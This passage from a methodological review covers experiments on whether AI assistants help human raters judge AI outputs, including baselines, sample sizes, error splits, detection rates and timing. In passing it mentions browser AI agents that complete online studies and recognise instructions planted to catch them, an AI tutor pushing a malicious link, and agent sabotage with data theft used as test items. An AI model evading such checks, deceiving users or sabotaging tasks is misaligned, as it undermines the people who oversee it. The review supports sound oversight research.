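"Unassisted" needs a definition, because a rater without the assistant may still have access to the web, and search engines often put an AI-written summary above the results. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters in every condition could do online research, so assisted raters had the assistant in addition to ordinary search.

Access to outside help is less clear in Shi and colleagues' study. Their instructions prohibited it for the agent-safety items. The other instructions they inspected did not say whether raters could search the web, and nobody knows how many did. The assistants had no search tool. On FACTS Search, an unassisted rater could therefore have looked up an answer while an assisted one read three candidate answers from a model that could not search. Assisted panels scored 26.3 points lower there, but the gap may reflect unequal access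 to search more than the effect of candidate answers as a form of help. Providing the same built-in search tool in all conditions, without AI summaries, would make clear what each group could access and record what it looked up.

Some participants will use AI even when the rules forbid it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve in writing, with or without a built-in assistant. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, and recorded when people left the page. In the group without AI, 31% left. The researchers also saved each draft once a minute, and checked the drafts of those who had left for pasted fragments of a chatbot conversation, telltale formatting or a sudden jump in length. They found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the group and sudden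 jumps in length for another 7%, 13% in all. Both checks would have missed a participant who used a chatbot on a phone and typed the answer in by hand.

In the assisted group, 84% used the assistant, so the two groups differed in AI use by about 71 percentage points. If the forbidden AI helped as much as the official assistant, the benefit of access over a baseline with no AI use would be around 18% larger than the measured benefit. Cruces and colleagues therefore consider their estimates conservative.

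In a test of oversight, hidden AI use in the unassisted group can also conceal harm caused by the assistance. Suppose raters working without AI would be right on 60% of the items that the assistant gets wrong, but 13% of the unassisted group secretly copy a chatbot that makes the same mistakes. The group's accuracy on those items falls to 52%. An assisted group that scores 52% would then appear unharmed, although assistance had lowered its accuracy by eight points.

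Such copying is hard to detect in short verdicts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from online workers. Of 100 with experience of free-text tasks, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, most often by their style, but style doesn't help identify a one-word answer such as "inaccurate". Tracking when participants leave the page doesn't help either if the task requires them to leave it to search.

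*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers by how much information their labels add beyond an AI model's answer. Two people who read an item carefully will tend to agree in ways the AI's label does not predict, while a worker who copies that label adds no information. The method relies on assumptions about how copied and careful answers correlate, which the paper checks on two datasets of subjective labels. The method may be harder to apply to factual items, because careful raters and the AI will often agree when both are right.

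*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes browsers with built-in AI agents that can complete an online study for a participant, and notes that these agents increasingly recognise instructions planted to catch them. For high-stakes tests, supervised sessions with known raters may be worth the cost.

Removing suspected AI users from the unassisted group undoes the random assignment. People who turn to a chatbot may be less skilled or less motivated than the rest, and similar people remain in the assisted group. The usual solution is to analyse everyone in the condition they were assigned to, as Cruces and colleagues did, and to show separately how the result changes when suspected users are excluded.

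### People who will not work without AI

A clean baseline also requires people who are willing to work without the assistance. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

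METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of those tasks.

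When developers refuse to join or hold back a task, they do so before random assignment, so the comparison stays fair but covers only the people and tasks for which AI matters less. Abandoning a task after assignment does more damage because the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer alike. METR's ideas for a new design include shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. It is also considering keeping each developer in one condition throughout. That would reduce the bias from task selection, but METR expects it to increase the bias from who takes part and make effects harder to detect.

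Rating studies avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the items. Raters can still decline, skip hard items or quit, so a study should report how many did so in each condition. Cruces and colleagues assigned 1,795 people, and similar shares finished with AI (64%) and without it (66%). Complete withdrawal counts are unavailable for the study by Shi and colleagues. Researchers can also tell people about both conditions before random assignment, pay them equally and promise the unassisted group a turn with the tool afterwards.

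### Labels and warnings

Raters respond to the source of advice as well as its content. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They randomly varied whether the mark appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system, and whether it was too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (the work deserved 2). A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

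When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it carried the AI label. The content was identical under both labels, so the label alone caused this difference. The teachers' own marks were 1.39 points from the fair mark under the human label and 1.59 points from it under the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). For lenient marks, the study detected no difference, but the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark to 0.41 points further away. Each teacher judged only one exercise, and real grading is rarely as clear-cut as in the study.

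Whether the label is a confound depends on the purpose of the test. If raters will know in practice that their help comes from an AI, the label is part of the assistance and should stay. If the aim is to compare AI critiques with human ones, both need the same label or none. A study can separate the effect of the content from that of the label by showing the same advice under different labels, as Goulas and colleagues did. Their result is also a reason to include both cases where the assistant wrongly condemns good outputs and cases where it wrongly passes bad ones.

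Instructions can also differ without anyone noticing. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, only the assisted groups read a tutorial section telling them that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical. The comparison with the baseline therefore measures the combined effect of the assistant and the warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, against 81.6% of those who were not. These figures are self-reported, and the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly, but they are reason enough to give the same warning with every form of assistance being compared. The unassisted group can read a passage of similar length on the unreliability of web sources.

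### How many judgements

Suppose unassisted raters are right 67% of the time and researchers want to detect a rise to 73%, about the gain that Jain and colleagues found with their best form of assistance. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices contribute the constants 1.96 and 0.84 to the standard formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.73 × 0.27) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 911 judgements per group

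The 911 judgements have to be independent, so each would need a different rater. Judgements from the same rater are correlated, because a careful rater tends to be right more often throughout. If each rater gives *m* judgements, and any two judgements from the same rater have a correlation of *r*, the total has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 36 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 2.75, so each group needs about 2,500 judgements from 70 raters.

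| Judgements per rater | Judgements needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 911 | 911 |
| 10 | 1,321 | 133 |
| 36 | 2,505 | 70 |
| 100 | 5,420 | 55 |

Collecting more judgements from the same raters soon stops helping. At this correlation, no rater can provide more information than 20 independent judgements would, so the study needs at least 46 raters per group, however many judgements each one makes.

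Using the same people in both conditions requires far fewer raters. If each rater judges 18 items with the assistant and 18 without, about 49 raters are enough, compared with 140 across two separate groups. This assumes that everybody benefits equally and that nothing carries over between conditions.

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting a rise from 67% to 70% takes about 3,750 independent judgements per group. Accuracy when the assistant is wrong is also harder to measure than overall accuracy. If the assistant errs on 20% of items, the 70 raters in the example provide only about 500 judgements on those items. At the same correlation, the study could reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% on those items, but could easily miss a fall of five points. A test large enough to show an overall benefit may therefore be too small to rule out substantial over-reliance.

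Jain and colleagues had about as many raters per group as in the example, but their main analysis used only 280 of the 611 sentences, those on which the AI was least confident. Judging by the standard error they report, a true rise from 67% to 73% would have reached statistical significance only a little over half the time. With so little power, statistically significant estimates tend to be larger than the true effect.

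### Raters and items as random effects

The sample-size formula allows for differences between raters but not between items. A mixed-effects model handles both. For yes-or-no outcomes, it predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds = *b* + *aX* + (*u* + *vX*) + (*s* + *tX*)

Here *X* is 1 with the assistant and 0 without it. The fixed effects are *b*, which sets the unassisted level, and *a*, the average effect of assistance. An *a* of 0.29 multiplies the odds of being right by about 1.33, which raises a rater's accuracy from 67% to 73%. Each rater has a value of *u* for general skill and a value of *v* for how much more or less than average the assistant helps them. Each item likewise has an *s* for how easy it is and a *t* for how much the assistant helps on it. These four are random effects,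 meaning the model treats the study's raters and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each population varies.

The term *t* matters a great deal in tests of oversight, because an assistant helps on the items it gets right and may do harm on the ones it gets wrong. Suppose the effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 40 items, the standard error of the average effect is at least about four points, even with thousands of raters. With 400 items, the minimum is 1.25 points. A model that ignores variation between items can give an estimate that looks very precise but would change with a different set of items.

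Jain and colleagues used mixed-effects models throughout, but their model comparing the ten groups had a random effect for participants and none for sentences. All the groups judged sentences from the same set, so difficulty should have been similar across groups. However, the model does not account for an effect that varies from sentence to sentence, so its result is better evidence about other raters judging the same sentences than about new sentences.

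Small studies sometimes have too little data to estimate all four random effects. A simpler check is to repeatedly resample both the raters and the items with replacement, recompute the difference each time, and see how much it varies.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Every study involves choices that could reasonably go another way. Jain and colleagues had to decide how to reduce several verdict options to two, whether "can't confidently assess" counts as an error (they decided it does), and how many tasks to keep from each person. If researchers make these choices after seeing the results, they may unintentionally choose the options that favour the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent analysts reanalysed data from published studies. They reached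 the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original estimate only 34% of the time.

Registering a study means depositing its plan in a public, dated record before collecting data. For a test of assistance, the plan should specify the main outcome, including whether it concerns individual verdicts or panels and, if panels, their size. It should also specify the number of raters and items, the stopping rule, the exact model, and how skipped or unreadable answers and suspected AI use will be handled. Cruces et al. and Goulas et al. both registered their experiments.

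The plan should also specify which comparisons count. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance against one baseline, and the only significant improvement in overall accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one *p*-value would fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Sharing a baseline lowers that figure somewhat. A common and cautious correction divides the 0.05 threshold by nine, giving 0.0056, which the result does not meet. The guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.005 for any new claim about the impact of AI. In the worked example, that would raise the number of raters needed per group from 70 to 119.

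After registering their plan, researchers may discover a fault that few would have foreseen, such as a script that rejects a full stop. They should correct it, record when they did so, and report the result both with and without the correction.

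## Scoring accuracy

The usual score is the share of a rater's verdicts that match the reference answers. This score can rise even while raters do worse on the items the assistant gets wrong, if the test contains few enough of those items.

### Splitting the average

Let *p* be the assistant's own accuracy, meaning the share of items on which its verdict is right. The rater's accuracy is then

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the assistant is wrong)

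The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, shows why the split matters. In one condition, Sonnet gave raters three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The accuracy of three-rater panels slipped from 62.5% to 61.7%, which looks like almost no effect. The two groups of items moved much further (the "Sonnet right" column follows from the published figures):

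| | Sonnet right (65.3% of items) | Sonnet wrong (34.7%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted panels | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Panels shown three candidates | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Difference | +7.3 points | −16.1 points | −0.8 points |

If the assistant were right on 95% of items and raters behaved as before within each column, overall accuracy would rise from 74.2% to 80.4%, and the reported gain would be six points. But the assistant would get 500 of 10,000 items wrong, and raters would judge 103 of those correctly with its help, compared with 184 without it.

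The average stays level when 7.3*p* = 16.1(1 − *p*), or at a model accuracy of *p* ≈ 0.69. Sonnet's accuracy was just below this, at 65.3%. The assistant that splits tasks into parts, which ran on Gemini, raised raters' accuracy by 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lowered it by 14.4 where Gemini was wrong. Its break-even point is about 0.56, and Gemini's accuracy was about 63%, so the raters' average rose by two points. Judged by these averages, the first assistant appeared slightly harmful and the second slightly helpful, although raters with either one corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

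The break-even point can change with the assistant's accuracy and with how the researchers average the results. A more accurate assistant would probably earn more trust, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot, so both columns would change. In the pooled figures, one dataset of cultural questions supplies 31% of the items. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with individual raters and gave each of the eight datasets equal weight. In that analysis, the three candidates gained 10.7 points where Sonnet was right and lost 12.6 where it was wrong (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 15.8), which puts the break-even point at about 0.54. The loss on Sonnet's errors holds up much better under the change of method than the overall average does.

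The effect on accuracy varied widely by dataset. Both assistants raised it by more than 30 points on 120 items about bias and fairness, but the three candidates lowered it by 6.2 points on a set of items about deception.

### What was on the rater's screen

The assistance may not have caused these differences, since there is no evidence of random assignment. Shi and colleagues also sorted items by the answer each model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On the two factual datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not. An item could therefore count as "Sonnet right" even when all three candidates the rater could choose from were wrong.

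One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the interface didn't show it to raters. It showed only smaller questions, some with answers filled in. The three assisted raters each started from a different filled-in answer and named a different wrong director. When results are split by whether the model was correct, these raters appear to have ignored a correct assistant.

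Such mismatches mix the two groups, which could make the assistant look less helpful where its advice was right and less harmful where it was wrong. A study can avoid this by recording what each rater saw and grouping judgements accordingly. If the display lists several candidates, the study also needs a separate category for items where the model's top-ranked candidate is wrong but another is right. Shi and colleagues found that, among raters who picked a listed candidate in such cases, only 11% chose the right one on deception items and 16% on items asking which of two replies a user preferred. The raters could not see the model's ranking, so they were not simply taking its top answer.

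### Opportunity, risk and the best possible router

If an organisation has both a human verdict and an AI verdict, it can use a router, a rule that decides which of the two to accept on each item. Shi and colleagues define two quantities that limit what a router can achieve:

opportunity = share of all items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of all items on which the human is wrong and the AI is right

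A perfect router picks the right verdict whenever there is one, so

accuracy of the best possible router = AI accuracy + opportunity

The perfect router's gain over the human or the AI, whichever scores higher, is the smaller of opportunity and risk. The human's score is the share of items both get right plus the opportunity, and the AI's score is that same share plus the risk. The perfect router's score is the sum of all three, so subtracting the higher of the other two scores leaves the smaller of opportunity and risk.

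| | Opportunity | Risk | Best possible router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted panels and Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 78.0% |
| Panels shown three candidates, and Sonnet | about 7% | about 11% | about 72% |
| Unassisted panels and Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | 76.6% |
| Panels with split tasks, and Gemini | about 8% | about 7% | about 71% |

The rows for assisted panels are calculated from the accuracies in each group. Splitting tasks into parts made the panels two points more accurate, but it lowered the maximum accuracy of a combined system by about five points. If the rater makes the final decision, the two-point gain is the relevant result. If a system combines the rater's verdict with the AI's, assistance may have removed much of the benefit of asking a human.

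The opportunity was smaller because the panels and Sonnet tended to err on the same items. If their mistakes had been unrelated, unassisted panels would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, and the opportunity would have been 21.7% instead of 12.7%. Shi and colleagues call this nine-point gap excess joint error. With the three candidates, it grows to about 14 points. For the same reason, a less accurate judge can be the more useful partner. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

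Real routers fell far short of the upper limit set by opportunity, so opportunity is a poor forecast of their performance. The study tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment method and human–AI pairing, and for each one reported the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with this favourable selection, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. One rule, which sent questions to unassisted panels when Gemini's confidence was low, chose the human answer on only 54 of 3,163 questions and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections.

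### Where a ten-point gain came from

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 items on specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and deception. They excluded 300 factual questions on which their model, GPT-5-mini, was almost never wrong. On the 952 test items drawn from the rest, unassisted panels scored 49.9% and the model scored 68.9%. The opportunity was only 8.9%. The best router scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which the study was far too small to confirm.

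The researchers then tested AI assistance on 122 test items chosen because the model's confidence in its answers was low. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

| | Model right (46 items) | Model wrong (76 items) | All 122 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted raters | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
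| Raters shown two candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points | +9.9 points |

When each difference is weighted by its share of the items, 6.6 points of the rise come from items the model got right and 3.3 from items it got wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. They also describe the pattern as over-reliance, noting that raters adopted 77% of the model's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones.

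The data support the conclusion about adoption better than the charge of over-reliance. On the model's errors, raters did slightly better with assistance, but the confidence interval runs from 2.2 points worse to 12.7 points better, so the assistance may have made no difference there. The 12-point gap between the gains on the two groups of items could also be chance, since its standard error is about seven points, judging by the widths of the published intervals.

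These results look milder than the 16-point loss with Sonnet's three candidates. The assistant in Xu and colleagues' study could search the web and run code, so even where its main answer was wrong, its second candidate or its explanation may have helped. Accuracy also had less room to fall, since unassisted raters were right on only 19.3% of the model's errors. The instructions let all raters, including the "unassisted" ones, consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

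Assistance raised the accuracy of individual raters by ten points, but it raised the accuracy of majority votes by only three, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Voting added 6.8 points to accuracy among unassisted raters and only 0.2 points among assisted raters, presumably because people who see the same suggestions make more of the same mistakes. A study that reports only individual scores would therefore overstate how much assistance improves a process that uses panels.

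Xu and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, sent raters the ones on which it had low confidence, and wrote the final answer itself. Overall accuracy was 26.3%, close to the unassisted 28.4%, but accuracy rose from 31.7% to 49.2% on factual search questions and fell to zero on the 17 deception items. In one deception item, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. These scores measure the combined system, since the rater did not give the final verdict.

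### Detection rate, false alarms and the criterion

When raters are asked to find flawed outputs, the kind of error they make matters as well as the number. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Raters can improve either rate at the expense of the other by flagging more or less often.

Signal detection theory, which underlies the research on visual search, puts numbers on sensitivity and the criterion. It assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of a flaw, that flawed outputs give more on average, and that the rater flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026)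 gives the standard formulas, where *H* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell flawed items from sound ones. A positive *c* means the rater demands a lot of evidence before flagging an item.

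Here is an invented example in which assistance lowers the detection rate from 80% to 65% and the false-alarm rate from 40% to 20%:

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 65% |
| Missed flaws | 20% | 35% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy, half the items flawed | 70% | 72.5% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.29 | +0.23 |

With assistance, raters' accuracy and sensitivity both improve, but they miss nearly twice as many flaws. They are slightly better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones and much more reluctant to flag. An assistant that passes most outputs could easily have this effect. The reluctance may be fixable, since raters with the new sensitivity could still catch 80% of flaws with a false-alarm rate of 35%, which is better than the unassisted result. The researchers might try instructions or incentives that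 favour flagging before they redesign the assistant.

The same concern applies to Shi and colleagues' results on plans for household robots, where raters decided whether the robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On unsafe plans that spelled out the objects and actions, unassisted panels were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with the three candidates and 84.9% with split tasks. Missed dangers therefore rose from 10.3% to 18.8% and 15.1%, respectively. Accuracy on safe plans increased. Over all the held-out robot tasks, panel accuracy was 84.1% with split tasks and 84.7% unassisted, so the overall average does not show the increase in missed dangers.

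Greater willingness to approve plans would explain both changes, but sensitivity may have changed too. Measuring sensitivity requires false-alarm rates as well as detection rates. For example, if unassisted panels had wrongly refused 20% of safe plans, panels shown the three candidates would have to wrongly refuse only 11% to match the unassisted sensitivity. A few unusually cautious people among the 11 unassisted raters could also account for part of the difference.

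The fall is worrying because unassisted people had a clear advantage here. Their panels correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the panels accepted.

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm also depends on what the reference answer records. Shi and colleagues ranked items by how much assisted and unassisted raters differed on them, then read some of the highest-ranked. In one, assisted raters were marked wrong for calling an agent's behaviour suspicious, although the transcript did contain the data theft that the assistant described. The label seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded. Xu and colleagues used this rule for transcripts from the same source, labelling one as deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. An overseer would want failed attempts flagged too, and the ranking helps find items whose labels need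 rechecking.

If a rater catches every flaw, *z*(*H*) is infinite and *d*′ has no finite value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items. Catching 20 flaws out of 20 then counts as a hit rate of 97.6%.

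Pooling raters before calculating *d*′ can also mislead. If one rater detects 93% of flaws with a 50% false alarm rate, and another detects 50% with a 7% false alarm rate, each has a *d*′ of about 1.5, but their combined rates give about 1.1. If an assistant led both to adopt the same threshold, the pooled figure would rise even though neither had become better at spotting flaws. Calculating *d*′ for each rater, or fitting a model that lets thresholds vary between raters, avoids this.

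### Measures of reliance

For designs in which raters judge first and then revise, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

relative AI reliance = cases where the rater switched from wrong to right ÷ all cases where the rater was first wrong and the advice was right

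relative self-reliance = cases where the rater stayed right ÷ all cases where the rater was first right and the advice was wrong

A rater who always copies the assistant scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. If a rater switches to the assistant's answer at random in a fixed share of disagreements, the two scores add up to 100%, so only a total above 100% shows that the rater can tell good advice from bad.

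In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined how well people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases, and when it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 80%. These two rates add up to 114%, only a little better than the 100% expected from switching at random.

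The AI's advice correctly contradicted people in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. People accepted 34% of the correct contradictions, which raised accuracy by about 7.1 points, and 20% of the wrong ones, which lowered it by about 2.6. Accepting all the advice would have produced a larger net gain of about eight points, but people would then have corrected none of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues conclude that people distinguished poorly between right and wrong advice and accepted too little advice overall.

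These measures leave out every case in which the rater and the assistant agreed at the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) excludes such cases on the ground that they do not clearly show reliance. This is a serious gap for oversight, because an assistant that confirms a rater's mistake may discourage the rater from looking again. In the Sonnet comparison, the panel and the model were both wrong on 22% of items even without assistance. The measures also require an initial verdict, so they do not apply to raters who see the advice from the beginning.

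Raters' scores are also hard to compare, because each rater is scored only on the items they initially got wrong. A strong rater's few mistakes may all be on hard items, and a rater with only two mistakes can score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

Researchers do not agree on names for the outcomes. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes. When a rater is wrong at first, receives correct advice and ends up right, this counts as appropriate or correct reliance in two schemes and as "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The review found little research on whether the main approaches agree or remain valid across fields. Publishing the counts for every combination of first verdict, advice and final verdict lets readers apply whichever definition they prefer.

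The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Merging the scores into one figure has the same problem as the average. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode the AI in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

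### Weighting errors by cost

Accuracy treats a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in oversight. If *f* is the share of outputs that are flawed, the expected cost per output is

cost = *f* × (1 − *H*) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *f*) × *F* × (cost of a false alarm)

In the invented example, assistance raised the miss rate by 15 percentage points and lowered the false-alarm rate by 20. When half the outputs are flawed, the change is harmful overall if a miss is more than 1.33 times as bad as a false alarm. When 1% are flawed, the threshold rises to 132 times. Among 10,000 outputs at that rate, the assisted raters would miss 15 more flaws and raise 1,980 fewer false alarms. At ten minutes of checking per false alarm, that saves 330 hours, which would justify missing 15 clumsy sentences but not 15 leaked passwords.

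The same two quantities, how common flaws are and what each error costs, determine the best criterion, as *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) both explain. If correct verdicts cost nothing, a rater should flag an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

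β = [(1 − *f*) ÷ *f*] × [(cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a miss)]

Raters' criteria imply how much weight they give to misses relative to false alarms. On the balanced items in the example, the unassisted raters' criterion would be ideal if a miss were 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the assisted raters' criterion would be ideal if a miss were about 0.8 times as bad. If the organisation considers misses far worse than false alarms, neither group is flagging enough.

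When results are split by whether the assistant was right, errors can also be weighted by the harm they do. Where people are there to catch the mistakes of an automated check that already runs, an error that both the check and the rater miss may do more harm than a rater's needless objection, which a second look can reverse. In the earlier calculation, the assistant is right 95% of the time, and assistance raises accuracy by 7.3 points when it is right and lowers it by 16.1 points when it is wrong. Average accuracy rises by six points, but the weighted result is a net loss if an error when the assistant is wrong counts more than 8.6 times as much as an error when it is right.

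Such ratios are judgements about consequences, so researchers should preregister them with the rest of the analysis or report the ratio at which the conclusion changes. When severity varies widely, each flaw needs its own weight, because an assistant that leads raters to catch ten more trivial errors but miss a dangerous one raises the detection rate while making oversight worse.

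## Measuring time, effort and confidence

In oversight, labour matters as well as accuracy. If an assistant makes raters more accurate but slower, an organisation may do better to hire more raters and leave them unassisted. An assistant can also change how confident raters feel, which is important in any process that uses confidence to decide whose answer to accept.

### Self-paced and fixed-time tests

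In a self-paced test, raters decide when to stop working on each item, and researchers record how long they took. In a fixed-time test, all raters have the same limit, such as the five minutes Bowman and colleagues allowed for each question about a story.

A self-paced test is closer to ordinary work, but people can trade speed for accuracy. Suppose unassisted raters take four minutes per item and are right 70% of the time, while assisted raters take six minutes and are right 75% of the time. The assistant may have helped them, or they may have done better only because they spent longer on each item. Two more minutes of ordinary searching might have brought the unassisted raters to 75%.

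A fixed time limit removes this ambiguity, but the result then depends on the limit. Raters given two minutes may have no time to read the assistant's output, while unassisted raters given twenty may find everything important by themselves. Testing at two or three limits shows how accuracy grows with time in each condition.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Measuring the time needed to reach a set standard combines speed and quality in one figure, but it requires a result that improves gradually, such as a program's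 running time, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so there was no unassisted baseline.

### Skewed times and idle raters

Most judging times are short, but a few are very long. Suppose five raters take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 48 minutes to judge an item. The mean is 12 minutes and the median is 3. The mean is the right figure for calculating wages, because multiplying it by the number of judgements gives the total time. The median is better for describing a typical judgement, since one idle rater hardly changes it.

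Analysing the logarithm of each time reduces the weight of very long times and expresses the difference between conditions as a ratio, such as "20% longer". Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) analysed METR's first developer trial this way in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They also used the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take to adjust for differences in difficulty.

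The 48 minutes in the example could be a lunch break or hard work. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the only unassisted rater who correctly identified the Danish film director took nearly ten minutes (583 seconds). A five-minute cut-off would have removed that search from the data. Jain and colleagues discarded times above an hour, which affected only a few tasks but would leave in a 48-minute lunch break. Recording mouse and keyboard activity helps distinguish breaks from work, although a rater reading a source in another window may look idle. Researchers should set the cut-off in advance and report how many task times it removes in each condition, because a confusing assistant may itself slow raters down.

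Time is also hard to define when people do something else while the AI works. In its second developer study, METR found that time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once, and some developers said they worked on unrelated tasks while they waited. A test with a slow assistant should therefore separately record active time, which matters for wages, and elapsed time, which matters for deadlines.

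Neither figure shows what raters did with the time. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the hours worked, in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers divided their time. For rating studies, logging each search and each source a rater opens takes less work. These logs would distinguish six minutes spent checking evidence from six minutes spent confused by the interface.

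### Slower fact-checking, with and without a bonus

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters took longer with every form of help. Search results alone added the most time, possibly because they gave raters the most to read. Selected evidence also added a lot, and the researchers suggest that raters may have opened the linked sites more often. Raters also tended to take longer when the assistant displayed its confidence.

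The study paid these raters by the hour and encouraged them to spend more time on fewer sentences, so they had little reason to hurry. The comparison also covered only sentences on which the AI had low confidence. Raters who are paid per item, or who check easier sentences, might use the same assistant to finish sooner.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether an accuracy bonus changed the results. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate. The bonus slowed raters by about the same number of minutes in each condition tested, but did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of them. Unassisted raters scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Those who saw search results and evidence scored 73.3% without it and 72.4% with it.

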